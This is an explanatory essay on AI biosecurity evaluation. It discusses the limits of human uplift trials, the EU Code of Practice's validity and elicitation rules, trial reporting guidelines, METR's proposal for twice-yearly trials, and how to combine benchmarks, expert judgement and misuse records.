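*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* applies a threshold to a three-arm randomised trial with 527 red teams and blinded evaluation by specialists. The results were below the threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological threats, and biological threats were the least concerning. Despite the large sample, the red teams are still proxies for attackers.

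Agreed limits still involve guesswork. The 5-point allowance for misusers is a judgement, and a developer that wants to release a model has a motive to keep it small. Outside experts could set it, and the agreement could include an expiry date so that people don't rely on a null result for models that nobody has tested. Critics could then dispute a particular number instead of rejecting every null result.

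### What the European code asks for

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers them a way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists benchmarks, red-teaming and "human uplift studies" among its examples of evaluation methods, but it doesn't require companies to run an uplift study.

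The code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Its examples of how to demonstrate internal validity include using large enough samples and measuring statistical power. It defines external validity as calibration that allows results "to be used as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". That wording suits a benchmark, but in an uplift trial the participants' behaviour matters as much as the model's. A developer could document the test environment thoroughly while saying little about who took part.

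The code's rules on elicitation come closest to addressing the problem of proxy participants. Developers must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing. On a strict reading, a trial that gives novices a four-hour introduction to AI wouldn't meet this standard if the scenario involves experienced users. The rule doesn't mention motivation or laboratory skill.

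A developer can address the rest under other provisions. It must include a safety margin for the limits of its assessments, and could use that margin to allow for differences between volunteers and misusers. It must tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasons for accepting a risk. It must also update its report if new developments "materially undermine the external validity" of its evaluations. The finding that 2026 models no longer make several of the older models' mistakes would be a good example of such a development for a company that had relied on the Boston result.

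The code's timetable is poorly suited to laboratory trials. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, but the Boston sessions alone took nearly twice that. A developer can avoid repeating some work by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, partly through benchmark scores. If the original assessment relied on a trial with an unrepresentative sample, the conclusion about the new model has the same weakness.

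American law puts more weight on disclosure. Paskov and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. These reports are more useful for judging a human trial if they describe the participants.

### Saying whom a result covers

*Principles and Guidelines* sets out 33 guidelines for trials like these, and several would make it harder to stretch a result too far. Researchers should define the target population separately from the sample, report how the two compare, and say where readers should not extrapolate. The title should name the kind of people studied. A statement for the Boston trial might read:

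These results come from adults near Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They used mid-2025 models without safety classifiers for up to 156 hours. The results do not cover trained biologists, organised groups, practised AI users or later models.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that evaluators should report uplift separately for each user group and level of expertise. It also recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, since a result for one may not apply to another.

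Under other guidelines, before starting a trial, researchers should register their plan, choose one main outcome, state how large an effect would matter in practice, and explain how they expect AI to help and how it might fail to. According to the guidelines, nobody can interpret a null result without that explanation. For example, researchers who expected AI to help mainly with choosing materials could check whether it did, even if few participants finished.

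Registered predictions record what people expected before a trial's result was known. Without the forecasts for the Boston trial, anyone could have said afterwards that they had expected novices to fail. The forecasts also show why the null result was informative: not everyone had expected it, so it gave some people reason to change their minds.

The guidelines' significance threshold suits misuse trials less well than their other recommendations. For new claims about AI's effects, they recommend p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to prevent false positives from setting precedents in a young field. But a trial with 90% power at the usual threshold has only about 67% at the stricter one, so it would miss a real effect about one time in three instead of one in ten. That may be a good trade-off in a study of office productivity, but when a trial tests for a dangerous capability, missing a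 real effect can be much worse than a false alarm. The guidelines reduce this problem by also advising researchers to treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence and to report confidence intervals. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

### Regular trials as a check on benchmarks

METR proposes running trials twice a year. Most models would still launch without one, but the trials would show whether a given benchmark score still indicates as much uplift as people think. If scores rose through several trials while uplift stayed flat, developers could worry less about the next high score. If uplift suddenly jumped, they would know that the benchmark had given too little warning, or that they had set its threshold too high.

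METR's proposal depends on the developer being able to tighten safeguards after a bad result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, and a trial six months later comes too late. METR also excludes cases where the danger between trials would be too great. Its proposal is therefore weakest for open models, whose developers also have no record of how people use them.

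Even for closed models, safeguards have to exist by the time a trial shows they are needed. METR says that classifiers for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to build, and it advises developers to build them early and think in advance about which results should switch them on. Anthropic similarly decided, after the model before Opus 4, to prepare ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them.

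### Combining evidence with different errors

Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with complementary designs, because no single trial can establish whether a system is safe. For the same reason, policy should also draw on other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human trials | A fair comparison of people with and without a model | Proxy participants, few tasks, slow results |
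| Benchmarks | Quick, repeatable tests of every model | No user and no physical work |
| Expert judgement | Can cover many kinds of attacker and routes to an attack | Experts may share mistaken assumptions |
| Misuse records | Real users with real aims | Only detected cases, and no control arm |

Combining sources of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But suppose instead that in 20% of cases the danger comes from a route that none of the tests covers, and that in the remaining cases each test independently misses 12.5% of the time. Each test still misses 30% overall, but all three miss the model about 20% of the time, and a fourth test that didn't cover that route either would hardly lower that figure.

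Some of the evidence on Opus 4 may share errors, because two of the organizations that helped produce it were also among Anthropic's advisers on which threats to worry about. Deloitte graded the plans in the acquisition trial, and SecureBio designed the virology benchmark on which Anthropic tracks its models. Few specialists work in this field, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but it makes agreement between the sources weaker evidence than it looks.

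A developer also has to decide what to do when sources of evidence disagree. If three independent tests each give a false alarm 10% of the time, and any one alarm triggers safeguards, a harmless model has a 27% chance of triggering them. Requiring all three tests to agree would almost eliminate false alarms but would miss many dangerous models. It is often better to find out why the sources disagree. The reanalysis of the Boston cloning task explained part of the gap between the models' high benchmark scores and the trial's null result.

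Each source can also supply a different part of one estimate, the expected number of extra attacks. That number depends on how many people try, how far they get before they need the model, how much it helps them, and whether safeguards stop them. A trial measures only how much the model helps. Governments and misuse records can help estimate how many people try, and red-teaming can test the safeguards. Anthropic says it will consult experts and monitor its traffic to revise its judgements about how many attackers there might be and how long they would need access to a model. Under the European code, developers should similarly draw on past incidents, expert interviews and monitoring after release.

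Of these sources, only misuse records give direct evidence about the target population, but a developer has few for a new model until people have used it. A lack of recorded misuse is also hard to interpret. If a developer finds no serious biological misuse in a year, there may have been no attackers, the safeguards may have deterred them, or they may have used another company's model.
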